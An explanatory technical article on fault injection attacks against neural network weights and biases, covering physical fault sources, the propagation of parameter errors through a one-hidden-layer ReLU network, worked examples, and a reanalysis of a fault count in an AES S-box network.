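# Fault injection attacks on neural network weights and biases: which parameters are most vulnerable, and why

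## How a network uses its weights and biases, and what a fault does to them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers, its weights and biases. Training sets them, and the device that runs the network reads them from memory each time it processes an input. A fault injection attack deliberately disturbs the device, for instance with a laser pulse, a dip in the supply voltage or an unusual pattern of memory accesses, so that some number changes and the network gives a wrong answer. The technique comes from cryptography, where a theoretical 1997 paper showed that hardware faults could break an encryption system. Neural networks became a target about twenty years later.

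Weights and biases are an unusual target for fault injection because a network with one wrong weight usually gives the same answer as before, whereas one wrong bit in a cipher nearly always produces a wrong result. An attacker is interested in the exceptions, and finding them requires looking at how the network uses each weight and bias.

### A network with one hidden layer

The smallest network that shows the whole problem takes input values $x_1, x_2, \dots$, combines them in a hidden layer of neurons, and then computes one output score for each class it can choose, say each digit from 0 to 9. In the notation of Alam, Bag and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks for Security-Critical Applications*, hidden neuron $j$ computes

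$$h_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i x_i\, w^{(1)}_{ij} + b^{(1)}_j\Big)$$

and output neuron $k$ computes

$$y_k = \sum_j h_j\, w^{(2)}_{jk} + b^{(2)}_k .$$

The activation function, ReLU, leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero. The network predicts the class with the highest score, $y_k$. Many classifiers then convert the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't change the prediction, and Alam and colleagues left it out of their hardware version.

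The two equations contain four kinds of parameter:

- first-layer weights $w^{(1)}_{ij}$, each between one input and one hidden neuron;
- hidden biases $b^{(1)}_j$, one for each hidden neuron;
- second-layer weights $w^{(2)}_{jk}$, each between one hidden neuron and one output;
- output biases $b^{(2)}_k$, one for each class.

A neuron multiplies each weight by one of its inputs, so the weight's influence depends on that input, whereas the bias is added to the sum whatever the inputs are. Weights are also far more numerous than biases. For example, a fully connected network with 19 inputs, 12 hidden neurons and 10 outputs has 228 weights in the first layer and 120 in the second, but only 12 hidden biases and 10 output biases.

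Some invented numbers make the arithmetic concrete. Take two inputs with values 1 and 2. The first hidden neuron has weights 0.5 and 1 and a bias of −0.5, so its sum is 2 and $h_1 = 2$. The second has weights 1 and −1 and a bias of 0.5. Its sum is −0.5, and ReLU makes that $h_2 = 0$. There are two classes, A and B. The weights from the first hidden neuron are 1.5 to A and 0.5 to B, and the output biases are 0.2 and 0.7. Class A scores 2 × 1.5 + 0.2 = 3.2 and class B scores 2 × 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.7. (The weights leaving the second hidden neuron make no difference here, since the network multiplies them by zero.)

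For a given input, the margin is the winning class's score minus a rival's, so if class A wins by 1.5, the margin is 1.5. With more than two classes, there is one margin for each rival. A fault changes the prediction when it drives one of these margins below zero, either by lowering the winner's score or by raising a rival's. A fault that only raises the winner's score is harmless at any size. The same network might have a margin of 0.1 on another input, so a given fault can be harmless for one image and change the prediction for the next. Any claim that a parameter tolerates faults therefore depends on which inputs were tested.

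### How memory holds the numbers

How far a fault can move a parameter depends on the format in which memory holds it. The ordinary 32-bit floating-point format works like scientific notation. One bit gives the sign $s$, eight bits give an exponent $E$, and the other 23 give the mantissa $m$, the digits after the point. The value is

$$(-1)^{s} \times 2^{\,E-127} \times 1.m .$$

*DeepLaser* (Breier, Hou and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of 2.43, which is $2^1 \times 1.215$ and so has 128 in its exponent field. Flipping one exponent bit changes the field to 136 and multiplies the value by 256, to 622.08. The 16-bit format FP16, common on graphics processors (GPUs), has the same layout with five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits.

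Small devices often use quantization instead. In int8, each weight is stored as a whole number from −128 to 127, and multiplying it by a scale factor shared by many weights gives its real value. With a scale of 0.02, a stored 75 means 1.5. The weight must lie between −2.56 and 2.54, so a fault can change it by at most 255 steps, or 5.1. A jump like the one from 2.43 to 622 is therefore impossible in the stored weights, though it might still occur in the scale factor, which is also stored and often in floating point.

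Biases usually get a wider format than weights. The product of two int8 numbers can reach 16,384 and a neuron adds up many such products, so the hardware keeps the running sum in 32 bits. The bias is added to that sum, so it is commonly stored as an int32, with a scale equal to the input's scale times the weight's. If those scales are 0.05 and 0.02, one step of the bias is worth 0.001 and a bias of 0.7 is stored as 700. At this scale, an int32 can represent biases above two million.

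Physical experiments provide some evidence that the format matters. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) reviews another group's tests of four formats under electromagnetic faults: 32-bit and 16-bit floating point, and 8-bit and 4-bit integers. The integers, especially the 8-bit ones, withstood a single fault better than floating point did, as the ranges above suggest they would.

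### What counts as a fault

A claim about vulnerability needs a fault model, which specifies the possible faults. The basic model is the bit flip, in which a single stored 0 becomes 1 or the reverse. *SoK* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes an election computer that counted 4,096 extra votes after a cosmic ray struck it. That number is $2^{12}$, the value of a single bit. Other models allow several flips at once, or replace the whole parameter with zero or a random value. Bit-set faults force a bit to 1, bit-reset faults force it to 0, and stuck-at faults hold it at one of those values. Unlike flipping a bit, forcing it to 1 changes nothing if it was already 1, so the outcome depends on what the memory contains.

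Alam and colleagues allow a fault in only one weight or bias per run, after a fault-free training phase, but let that parameter take any value its format can hold. A parameter that tolerates every possible value also tolerates any single bit flip, so this fault model is a good basis for calling a parameter fully tolerant. The restriction to one location limits the attacker and is easier to question. They argue that attacks on ciphers need a small, contained error and that faults in many places tend to produce useless output, but neither reason applies to an attacker who only wants a classifier to fail.

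The effect of a fault also depends on where in the computation it occurs. *SNIFF* (Breier, Jap and colleagues, 2020) lists the points where an error can enter a single neuron: the inputs, the weights, the products of the two, the bias, the sum and the activation function. Only the weights and the bias are stored parameters. An error in a weight affects one neuron, while an error in an earlier neuron's output affects every neuron that takes that output as input. *SNIFF* rates a bias fault as a slight disturbance and a fault in the sum as a potentially large one. The equations don't support that distinction, because the bias is a term of the sum and an error in it changes the sum by the same amount. The size of the error depends on the number format and the fault model.

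The *DeepLaser* experiments are the standard example of a fault in computation. Breier and colleagues ran small networks on an Arduino board and used a laser to make the processor skip a single instruction inside an activation function. The code for ReLU has two branches, one that copies a positive value and one that writes zero, and the skipped instruction was the jump that separates them. The processor therefore copied the value and then overwrote it with zero, so the neuron output zero for any input. With the sigmoid function, which squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1, an output $y$ became $1-y$, and with tanh it became $-y$. Softmax gave no usable result. In simulations on a larger digit classifier, they estimated that an attacker would have to hit at least half the neurons in the chosen layer, or three quarters with ReLU, to cause errors more than half the time. Because the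 weights and biases stayed correct throughout, these faults show how robust a program is but give little information about which stored parameters are fragile.

### Where faults come from

Laser light on a chip's transistors produces small currents that can change individual bits. In *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models*, Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this on the flash memory of a 32-bit microcontroller. On such chips, the flash holds the weights and biases, and a separate working memory holds the hidden values. By positioning the laser, they could choose which of the 32 bits of a word to change as the processor read it, and a second beam let them change two. They could only turn a 0 into a 1, not the reverse. The stored data stayed intact, so the wrong value existed only for that one read, but the effect on a single prediction is the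 same as if the stored parameter were wrong. Someone has to open the chip's package before the attack. Liu and colleagues estimate that the equipment costs from 500 to more than 50,000 dollars.

**Electromagnetic pulses** from a coil close to the chip disturb the circuits beneath it, and the package can stay closed. Sources disagree about how precise the pulses are. The *SoK* survey describes the effect as local but rules out aiming at a single bit, while *SNIFF*, by Breier and colleagues, cites work that set and reset precise bits in memory cells. Both may be right if a pulse can change a single bit but the attacker can't choose which one. Imprecise faults can still do damage. In one experiment reviewed by Hommes and colleagues, pulses corrupted weights in the permanent memory of a development board and reduced accuracy by up to 40%. In another, 21% of pulses caused misclassifications on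 a commercial Intel accelerator, without the attacker knowing its inner workings.

**Clock and voltage glitches.** In a digital circuit, every signal has to arrive before the next tick of the clock. If a tick comes early, or a drop in voltage slows the signals down, the circuit captures a wrong value. Experiments cited in the *SoK* survey found that the two methods produce identical faults. The equipment costs 50 to 600 dollars, but the disturbance affects the whole chip and usually disrupts the program by skipping an instruction or ending a loop too soon. *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026) describes clock glitches as the more predictable of the two, though they require access to the wiring that distributes the clock. Both methods are of minor importance for stored parameters. Hommes and colleagues tabulate six earlier entries with clock or voltage glitches on neural networks,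 and none lists a controlled change of data. Their own attack achieves controlled changes with both voltage glitches and electromagnetic pulses, but it targets the network's input and intermediate results, not the stored weights and biases.

**Rowhammer** needs no equipment, only a program running on the same machine as the victim. Main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, and very frequent access to one row of cells drains charge from the rows beside it until some bits flip. Most cells do not flip, so the attacker depends on the victim's data lying on one that does. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports the first such flips on a separate graphics card, eight of them in the four memory banks tested. In each of five image classifiers, flipping the top exponent bit of one FP16 weight lowered accuracy by 56 to 80%. The attack assumes that the attacker shares the card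 with the victim and that the card's error correction is off.

An attacker limited to eight flips has little choice of target, but a more recent attack can flip far more bits. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA cards, again with error correction off, and showed that turning it on no longer rules out the attack. On the card model that both studies used, the newer attack found about one weak cell per 70,000 bits, up from about one per 500 million.

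### What the attacker knows

Khalid, Hanif and Shafique (2021), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks*, give the usual terms for an attacker's access and goals. A white-box attacker has full access to the trained network, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker sees only its inputs and outputs. A targeted attack aims to produce one particular wrong answer, and an untargeted attack aims to cause as many errors as possible.

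Most published attacks that choose which parameters to target assume white-box access. They rank parameters by the gradient, the rate at which the network's error changes as each parameter changes, and computing it requires the weights. An attacker without the weights can do little better than inject faults at random, which is how the *DeepLaser* simulations modelled such an attacker.

The white-box assumption can be realistic, because many products take a public network and retrain only its last layer, so anyone can download most of the parameters. Breier and colleagues' *SNIFF* addresses this situation. It showed in simulation that an attacker could recover the missing layer by flipping the sign of one intermediate value at a time, comparing the outputs, and calculating the weights and biases from them. A stronger assumption, often unstated, is that the attacker can also change the chosen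 bit in a real device. Dumont and colleagues reported in 2021 that most of the attacks they reviewed had only been simulated.

### From accidents to chosen faults

The first studies of faults in neural networks dealt with accidental hardware failures. In the 1990s, the worry was hardware that wears out or leaves the factory defective. In their 1995 paper on complete and partial fault tolerance, Phatak and Koren considered permanent failures and examined how much spare hardware a designer must add before no single failure can affect the result. Their results were discouraging for complete tolerance but fairly encouraging for partial tolerance, where the network gives the right output under most faults. Alam and colleagues draw similar conclusions from the research of that era. They report that an ordinary network of weighted sums is never completely tolerant, but that designers can make it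 more tolerant by adding noise during training, making the network larger, or running several copies and taking a vote.

Partial fault tolerance is reassuring when faults are accidental, because the average fault matters most, but it is less reassuring against an attacker. Alam and colleagues fired a laser at random moments while a network computed one step of the AES cipher, and the network still produced the right result despite 87% of the faults. That might be acceptable for a device exposed to stray radiation, but not for a cipher, because one well-placed fault can be enough to break AES and an attacker may try again.

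*Fault injection attack on deep neural network* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2017) proposed two attacks on a network's parameters, one that alters a single bias and one that uses gradients to select weights, and tested both in simulation. A year later, *DeepLaser* used physical faults. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) compared chosen faults with random ones on the same image classifier, ResNet-18, which has 93 million bits of parameters. A hundred random bit flips reduced its accuracy by less than 1%, while thirteen chosen flips reduced it from 69.8% to 0.1%.

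## How an error in each kind of parameter reaches the output

An error in a stored parameter passes through only a few multiplications, a sum or two and sometimes a ReLU before it reaches the output scores, and these operations determine how much of it reaches the prediction. Alam and colleagues analysed a network with one hidden layer and derived a limit for each of the four kinds of parameter, below which an error can't change the prediction. Their approach is sound, but one of the published formulas contains a mistake and another ignores part of what ReLU does.

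Suppose a fault changes a single parameter by an amount $\delta$, which may be positive or negative. For a given input, let $c$ be the class that wins without the fault and $r$ any rival. The margin over that rival is $m_r = y_c - y_r$. If $\Delta y_k$ stands for the change in the score of class $k$, the prediction survives when

$$\Delta y_r - \Delta y_c < m_r \quad \text{for every rival } r .$$

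The prediction stays the same as long as no other class's score gains on the winning score by as much as the margin. (If the two scores end up exactly equal, the outcome depends on how the software breaks ties.) This condition applies to every kind of parameter, but the way $\delta$ changes the scores depends on the kind.

### Output biases

An output bias is a term in only one score. Adding $\delta$ to $b^{(2)}_k$ therefore adds $\delta$ to $y_k$ and leaves the other scores alone:

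$$\Delta y_k = \delta .$$

If class $k$ is a rival, only an increase can change the prediction, which stays the same as long as $\delta < m_k$. If class $k$ is the winner, only a decrease can change it, and the decrease must be smaller than the smallest margin to leave the prediction intact, because the closest rival overtakes first.

The network does not scale this error. A fault of 0.7 moves the score by 0.7 on every input, so the tolerable error is the margin. A large enough increase makes class $k$ win on every input, so no output bias could withstand errors of unlimited size. Alam and colleagues found the output biases of their network fully tolerant, which must mean that the stored integers could not change enough to overcome the margins.

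### Second-layer weights

The network multiplies the second-layer weight $w^{(2)}_{jk}$ by the hidden value $h_j$ before adding the product to the score of class $k$. With the fault, the product becomes $h_j (w^{(2)}_{jk} + \delta)$, so

$$\Delta y_k = \delta\, h_j .$$

An error in an output weight also changes only one score, and the limits are those for an output bias divided by $h_j$. An increase of $\delta$ in a rival's weight is harmless while $\delta < m_k / h_j$, and a decrease in the winner's weight is harmless while its size is below the smallest margin divided by $h_j$. When $h_j$ is zero, an error of any size is harmless.

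The hidden value thus multiplies any error in the weight, so the effect on the score changes with the input. An error of 0.2 in the weight moves the score by 1 when $h_j = 5$, but by only 0.02 when $h_j = 0.1$. With ReLU, the hidden value is never negative, so raising a weight either raises the score or leaves it unchanged. The output of tanh can be negative, so raising a weight can raise the score for one input and lower it for another.

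*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with 4-bit parameters. On the example's input, one hidden neuron outputs 1, and its weight to the second class is −0.14. The second class scores −0.14 and loses to the first, which scores 0. Flipping the sign bit raises the weight to 1, an error of 1.14, so the second class scores 1 and wins. The other hidden neuron outputs 0 on this input, so no fault in its outgoing weights could change either score.

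### Hidden biases

An error in a hidden bias has to pass through ReLU before it can reach any score. Let $z_j$ be the sum that hidden neuron $j$ computes before ReLU. The fault changes the sum to $z_j + \delta$, and the hidden value changes by

$$\Delta h_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_j + \delta) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_j) .$$

Hidden neuron $j$ feeds every output neuron, so every score moves, each by this change times its own weight:

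$$\Delta y_k = \Delta h_j\, w^{(2)}_{jk} .$$

Putting this into the general condition gives

$$\Delta h_j \,\big(w^{(2)}_{jr} - w^{(2)}_{jc}\big) < m_r \quad \text{for every rival } r .$$

When an error changes a hidden value, the margin between two output scores shifts by that change times the difference between the two outgoing weights. If the hidden value rises by 2 and the outgoing weights are 5 and 5.1, the scores rise by 10 and 10.2, so the margin shifts by only 0.2.

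How much of $\delta$ gets through ReLU depends on whether the neuron was active, meaning its sum was positive. In an active neuron, the hidden value changes by exactly $\delta$, except that it cannot fall below zero. If $z_j = 1$, the hidden value falls by 1 whether the bias falls by 1 or by 1,000. In an inactive neuron, a decrease has no effect, and an increase has an effect only if it brings the sum above zero. If $z_j = -1$, raising the bias by 1.5 raises the hidden value by only 0.5.

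Alam and colleagues leave this clipping out. They write the faulty hidden value as $h_j \pm \delta$, which is correct only if the neuron is active both before and after the fault. Their published condition is therefore the one above with $\delta$ in place of $\Delta h_j$. The omission can only make the condition too strict. ReLU can shrink or stop an error, but it can't enlarge it or change its direction, so a hidden bias that satisfies the published condition tolerates the fault. A bias that violates the condition may tolerate the fault too.

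*From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of random bit errors, includes the clipping. It gives the same two cases for an active neuron. The hidden value changes by the full error if the sum stays positive, and is lost entirely if it doesn't. The paper calls the inactive case symmetric, but that isn't quite right, because an inactive neuron's output can only move up, while an active neuron's can move up or down.

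Decreasing a hidden neuron's bias can at most switch the neuron off. If the network would still choose the same class without neuron $j$, then no decrease in its bias can change the prediction. An increase can raise $h_j$ without limit, until its contribution outweighs everything else in the scores and the network chooses whichever class has the largest weight from that neuron. On a set of inputs that covers all the classes, the predictions therefore stay the same under every possible increase only if the neuron's outgoing weights are all equal, in which case the neuron does not help distinguish the classes.

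For this reason, Bacellar and colleagues rank ReLU last among the activation functions they compare for large errors. Sigmoid and tanh level off, so a huge error in the sum produces only a moderate error in the output. A sigmoid neuron always outputs a value between 0 and 1, so a fault in its bias can shift the margin between two outputs by at most the difference between the neuron's weights to those outputs. The ranking does not cover errors in second-layer weights, which do not pass through the activation function. ReLU has an advantage for those weights because it produces exact zeros and a sigmoid never does.

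### First-layer weights

A first-layer weight contributes $x_i w^{(1)}_{ij}$ to the sum of hidden neuron $j$. Changing the weight by $\delta$ changes the sum by $(w^{(1)}_{ij} + \delta)x_i - w^{(1)}_{ij} x_i$, which is just $\delta x_i$. From there the error takes the same path as an error in the hidden bias:

$$\Delta h_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_j + \delta x_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_j), \qquad \Delta y_k = \Delta h_j\, w^{(2)}_{jk} .$$

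The error also survives under the same condition as an error in a hidden bias, with this new $\Delta h_j$. An error in one stored number therefore reaches every score, even though only one neuron uses that number.

The original value of the weight cancels out of this derivation. In equation (7) of the paper by Alam and colleagues it does not. For an active neuron, the limit on the size of $\delta$ should be

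$$\frac{y_c - y_r}{\big|\,x_i \big(w^{(2)}_{jr} - w^{(2)}_{jc}\big)\big|}$$

whenever the error favours the rival. The paper prints the first-layer weight $w^{(1)}_{ij}$ where the derivation gives the input $x_i$. The poster that Alam and colleagues made for the same work has the same formula, so the substitution is probably not a typesetting error.

Taken literally, the printed formula would mislead a designer about which weights need protection. It would make a large weight look fragile even if its input is always zero, in which case no error in the weight can have any effect. A weight stored as zero would seem able to tolerate any error, although an error in it matters whenever its input is not zero. In the network that Alam and colleagues built, the inputs are single bits and the weights are integers, so the printed limit on error can be too high only for weights stored as zero. The mistake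 doesn't affect their counts of harmful faults, because they obtained those by trying every possible faulty value.

When a network's inputs are only 0 or 1, an error in a first-layer weight has no effect if that weight's input is 0, and the same effect as an equal error in the neuron's bias if it is 1. The network of Alam and colleagues reads a byte as eight such inputs, and each bit is 0 in 128 of the 256 possible bytes. Every fault in a first-layer weight is therefore harmless for half of those bytes, even before counting the bytes for which ReLU or the margins mask the error.

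### What masks a fault

A fault is masked when the network's arithmetic removes the error before it can change a margin. Multiplication by zero masks faults most completely. A first-layer weight can take any finite value without effect while its input is zero, and so can a second-layer weight while its hidden neuron is inactive. Bias errors are not masked this way because biases are not multiplied by an input or activation.

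How long the masking lasts depends on the data. If black is encoded as zero and one corner pixel is black in every image, every weight attached to that pixel is fully tolerant. A single image with a white speck in that corner can expose errors in those weights. Similarly, if a hidden neuron is inactive on every test input, all its outgoing weights are fully tolerant. Its bias may not be, because a large enough increase would activate the neuron.

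Bacellar and colleagues calculate how much zero inputs reduce the error from random faults. They assume that every bit of every weight flips independently with the same small probability, and they derive the expected squared error in a neuron's sum. The part due to the spread of the errors grows in proportion to the number of non-zero inputs, and the part due to their non-zero average grows with the square of that number. If ReLU in the previous layer has set nine tenths of the inputs to zero, these parts fall to roughly a tenth and a hundredth of their values for a fully active layer. The calculation averages over random faults, so it is of little use for predicting the effect of an attacker who can choose a weight whose input is not zero.

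Some very small networks use lookup tables in place of arithmetic. A table with six binary inputs has 64 entries, and flipping one entry changes the table's output for only one of the 64 input patterns. Flipping a bit of a weight, by contrast, changes the neuron's sum on every input for which the corresponding feature is non-zero. An error in a weight can therefore affect many more inputs. It leaves the predicted class unchanged when the feature is zero, when ReLU outputs zero with or without the error, or when the change is too small to overcome the margin between the top two classes.

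ReLU clipping masks faults in hidden biases and first-layer weights. Nearly equal outgoing weights from the affected hidden neuron to the top-scoring class and each close rival also partly protect against these faults, because the error then shifts those classes' scores by similar amounts. Neither effect protects against faults in second-layer weights or output biases, which change the scores directly.

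Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, confirm these multipliers by a separate route. They let every weight in one layer change at once, each by at most $\epsilon$, and ask how far the margin between two classes can move. For a network with one hidden layer, their upper bounds are

$$\epsilon \sum_i |x_i| \; \sum_j \big|w^{(2)}_{jc} - w^{(2)}_{jr}\big| \quad \text{(first layer)}, \qquad 2\epsilon \sum_j h_j \quad \text{(second layer)} .$$

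The first-layer bound contains the inputs and the differences in outgoing weights but no first-layer weights, which agrees with the corrected form of equation (7). The second-layer bound has a factor of 2 because the worst case lowers all of the winner's weights and raises all of the rival's.

You can't rank the four kinds of parameter from the formulas alone, because the size of an error's effect depends on the actual numbers. An error in a second-layer weight is multiplied by the hidden value, which can be large, but it affects only one score. An error in a first-layer weight is multiplied by the input, which designers often scale to lie between 0 and 1, but the outgoing weights then multiply the error again and carry it to all the scores.

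### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes. Hidden neuron 1 has weights 2 and 1 from the two inputs and a bias of −1. Hidden neuron 2 has weights −1 and 3 and a bias of 0. The scores are

$$y_A = 3h_1 + h_2, \qquad y_B = h_1 + 4h_2 + 1 .$$

On the input (1, 0), neuron 1 computes 2 − 1 = 1 and outputs 1. Neuron 2 computes −1 and outputs 0. Class A scores 3 and class B scores 2, so the output is A, with a margin of 1.

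The network has twelve parameters. The table gives the scores of A and B after changing each parameter in turn by ±0.4 and by ±2. Cases where B wins are in bold.

| Parameter | Value | −0.4 | +0.4 | −2 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output bias of A | 0 | 2.6, 2 | 3.4, 2 | **1, 2** | 5, 2 |
| Output bias of B | 1 | 3, 1.6 | 3, 2.4 | 3, 0 | **3, 4** |
| Weight, neuron 1 to A | 3 | 2.6, 2 | 3.4, 2 | **1, 2** | 5, 2 |
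| Weight, neuron 1 to B | 1 | 3, 1.6 | 3, 2.4 | 3, 0 | **3, 4** |
| Weight, neuron 2 to A | 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Weight, neuron 2 to B | 4 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Bias of neuron 1 | −1 | 1.8, 1.6 | 4.2, 2.4 | **0, 1** | 9, 4 |
| Bias of neuron 2 | 0 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | **4, 6** |
| Weight, input 1 to neuron 1 | 2 | 1.8, 1.6 | 4.2, 2.4 | **0, 1** | 9, 4 |
| Weight, input 2 to neuron 1 | 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
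| Weight, input 1 to neuron 2 | −1 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | **4, 6** |
| Weight, input 2 to neuron 2 | 3 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |

A still wins after each of the 24 changes of ±0.4, but some changes reduce its margin more than others. Lowering A's output bias by 0.4 reduces the margin from 1 to 0.6. Lowering neuron 1's bias by the same amount reduces it to 0.2, because the neuron's outgoing weights differ by 2, which doubles the error's effect on the margin. Lowering neuron 1's bias by slightly more than 0.5 would make B win.

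Of the 24 changes of ±2, eight change the prediction. Six others widen the margin between the scores. For example, raising the bias of neuron 1 takes A to 9 and B to only 4. The remaining ten have no effect on either score. Eight of these are changes to the two weights from input 2, which is zero, and the two weights leaving neuron 2, which is inactive. Changing any one of these four weights by any amount has no effect. The other two are decreases of 2 in the bias of neuron 2 and in its weight from input 1, which only lower the input to a neuron that is already inactive.

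Clipping also reduces the effect of an error in the bias of neuron 1. Without clipping, a decrease of 2 would bring the hidden value from 1 to −1, and A would trail by 3. ReLU stops the hidden value at 0, so A trails by only 1, but the prediction still changes. For neuron 2, whose sum starts at −1, clipping raises the limit for an increase in the bias from one third to four thirds. Each unit of $h_2$ reduces A's margin by three units, but the first unit added to the bias only brings the sum up to zero.

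The same network shows the effect of the mistake in equation (7). For the weight from input 1 to neuron 1, whose value is 2, the printed formula allows a decrease of up to 0.25, but the true limit is 0.5. The table shows that the network tolerates a decrease of 0.4. For the weight from input 2 to neuron 1, the printed formula gives a limit of 0.5, although that weight has no limit on this input.

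In this example, the bounds of Tsai and colleagues guarantee that A keeps winning if all the second-layer weights change at once by less than 0.5 each, which is the exact limit. For the first-layer weights, they guarantee this only if each change is less than 0.2. The exact limit is again 0.5, so the bound is safe but stricter than necessary, because it includes a possible contribution from neuron 2, which stays inactive.

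### The same parameters on other inputs

The table covers a single input. If each of the network's two input values can be 0 or 1, there are four possible inputs, and the set of vulnerable parameters is different for each.

| Input | Scores of A and B | Margin | Parameters for which a change of +2 or −2 alters the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3, 2 | 1 | 8: all except the weights from input 2 and the weights leaving neuron 2 |
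| (1, 1) | 8, 11 | 3 | 10: all except the two output biases |
| (0, 0) | 0, 1 | 1 | 3: both output biases and the bias of neuron 1 |
| (0, 1) | 3, 13 | 10 | none |

The four parameters that tolerated every error on (1, 0) all become vulnerable on (1, 1), because input 2 is now 1 and neuron 2 is active. Errors in the output biases could change the prediction on (1, 0), where the margin was 1, but not on (1, 1), where it is 3. An error of 2 in a second-layer weight overcomes that margin, because the hidden values on (1, 1) are both 2 and the error moves a score by 4. More parameters are therefore vulnerable on (1, 1) than on (1, 0), despite the wider margin. On the blank input (0, 0), both hidden neurons output zero and all eight weights are masked, so only the biases are possible targets.

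Every parameter tolerates a change of ±2 on the input (0, 1), but none tolerates it on all four inputs. If the fault model allows only ±0.4, all twelve parameters are fully tolerant on all four inputs. Tolerance therefore depends on the set of inputs and the range of faults as well as the parameter, and a claim that a weight or bias is safe has a definite meaning only if it specifies both.

Zhang and colleagues build this into their formal definition, in which a network is tolerant with respect to a region of inputs and an attacker who can alter a given number of bits in each of a given number of parameters. Their tool, BFAVerifier, replaces one parameter with the range of values that the allowed flips could produce, follows that range through the network, and checks whether the predicted class can change anywhere in the input region. Passing this check proves that those flips cannot change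 the prediction, but failing it may only mean that the estimated range was too loose, in which case a slower, exact method can often settle the question.

They applied the faster method to networks that recognise handwritten digits, sampling up to 100 weights and 100 biases per layer. In the 4-bit networks, with the image held fixed and one flip allowed, it proved 98.55% of the sampled parameters safe. Allowing up to four flips, which lets a 4-bit parameter take any value, reduced this only to 98.07%. A single flip can already change the sign bit, which produces the largest jump, so further flips add little. Letting the pixels vary as well had a greater effect, lowering the proportion to about 96% for one flip and 95% for four in the largest region tested. Part of that drop may reflect looser estimates over a larger region rather than actual vulnerability.

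These percentages are for a single image, or a small region around it, so the proportion of parameters that are safe for every image in a test set could be much lower. In an 8-bit network with five hidden layers of 50 neurons, Zhang and colleagues proved 99.9% of the parameters safe against a single bit flip on an average image. But for each of the 20 images tested, they used the exact method to find a single bit flip that changed the prediction.

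## A count of every possible single fault in one small network

A network that reads a single byte has only 256 possible inputs, so researchers can test all of them before calling a weight fully tolerant of faults. A digit classifier has too many possible images for this. Alam and colleagues trained a one-byte network to compute one step of the AES cipher, changed each parameter in turn to every other value in its range, and ran all 256 inputs after each change. Their totals allow a direct comparison of the four kinds of parameter, but this comparison gives a different result from the one they describe.

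### Why a cipher needs near-perfect tolerance

AES encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes, over at least ten rounds. Each round mixes part of the secret key into the data and replaces every byte with another one from a fixed table of 256 entries, called the S-box. The network does both jobs for one byte. It reads a byte $x$ and produces

$$f(x) = S(x \oplus k),$$

where $S$ is the S-box, $k$ is one byte of the key, and $\oplus$ (exclusive or) gives a 1 wherever two bits differ. Training builds $k$ into the weights and biases, so each network works for only one key byte.

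An image classifier that gets one picture in a hundred wrong is still useful, but a cipher that gets one byte wrong produces a message that the recipient can't decrypt correctly. An attacker who compares the faulty output with the correct one may also learn the key. *Differential Fault Analysis of the Advanced Encryption Standard Using a Single Fault* (Tunstall, Mukhopadhyay and Ali, 2011) shows that one random fault in one byte at the start of the eighth round narrows the key to about $2^{32}$ candidates, and that a second stage of analysis leaves about $2^8$, or 256. The shortest AES key has $2^{128}$ possible values.

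The network therefore has to be right on all 256 inputs before any fault, and Alam and colleagues kept only networks that were. They also had some reason to hope that the networks would tolerate faults. In the laser test that prompted the work, an earlier network survived most of the faults, while an ordinary lookup table gave the right byte only 19.1% of the time, according to their poster. The earlier network's wrong answers always differed from the right one in exactly one bit, probably because it had one output neuron for each bit. The table's errors were distributed about as they would be for random bytes.

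### The count

The network in the main experiment has eight inputs, one for each bit of $x$, 128 hidden neurons with ReLU, and 256 outputs, one for each possible byte. The S-box produces every byte exactly once, so each output neuron must have the highest value of all the outputs for exactly one of the 256 possible values of $x$.

After training, Alam and colleagues converted the parameters to integers, keeping one bit after the binary point. Taken literally, this means each integer is a number of halves, so 1.5 becomes 3. Each case in their count combines one parameter, one faulty value for it and one input. The network gave a wrong output in 6,978 of the 264,011,776 cases, or about one in 37,800. These figures are for the network trained with the key byte 0x25 (37 in decimal).

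| Kind of parameter | Number | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs per parameter | Largest possible share with any harmful fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer weights | 1,024 | 147 | 0.14 | 14% |
| Second-layer weights | 32,768 | 6,810 | 0.21 | 21% |
| Hidden biases | 128 | 21 | 0.16 | 16% |
| Output biases | 256 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The counts of wrong outputs come from the paper. The last two columns, which are not in the paper, are those counts divided by the number of parameters of each kind.

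Faults in second-layer weights cause about 46 times as many wrong outputs as faults in first-layer weights, mostly because the second layer has 32 times as many weights. Second-layer weights make up 95.9% of the parameters and cause 97.6% of the wrong outputs, while first-layer weights make up 3.0% and cause 2.1%. An attacker who hit one weight at random would therefore cause only about one and a half times as many wrong outputs, on average, in the second layer as in the first.

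Even that difference is hard to interpret. The paper doesn't give the range for each kind of parameter, and a kind with a wider range has more faulty values to try, so it has more chances to cause an error. The hidden biases caused only 21 wrong outputs in total, few enough that a single sensitive bias could have caused them all.

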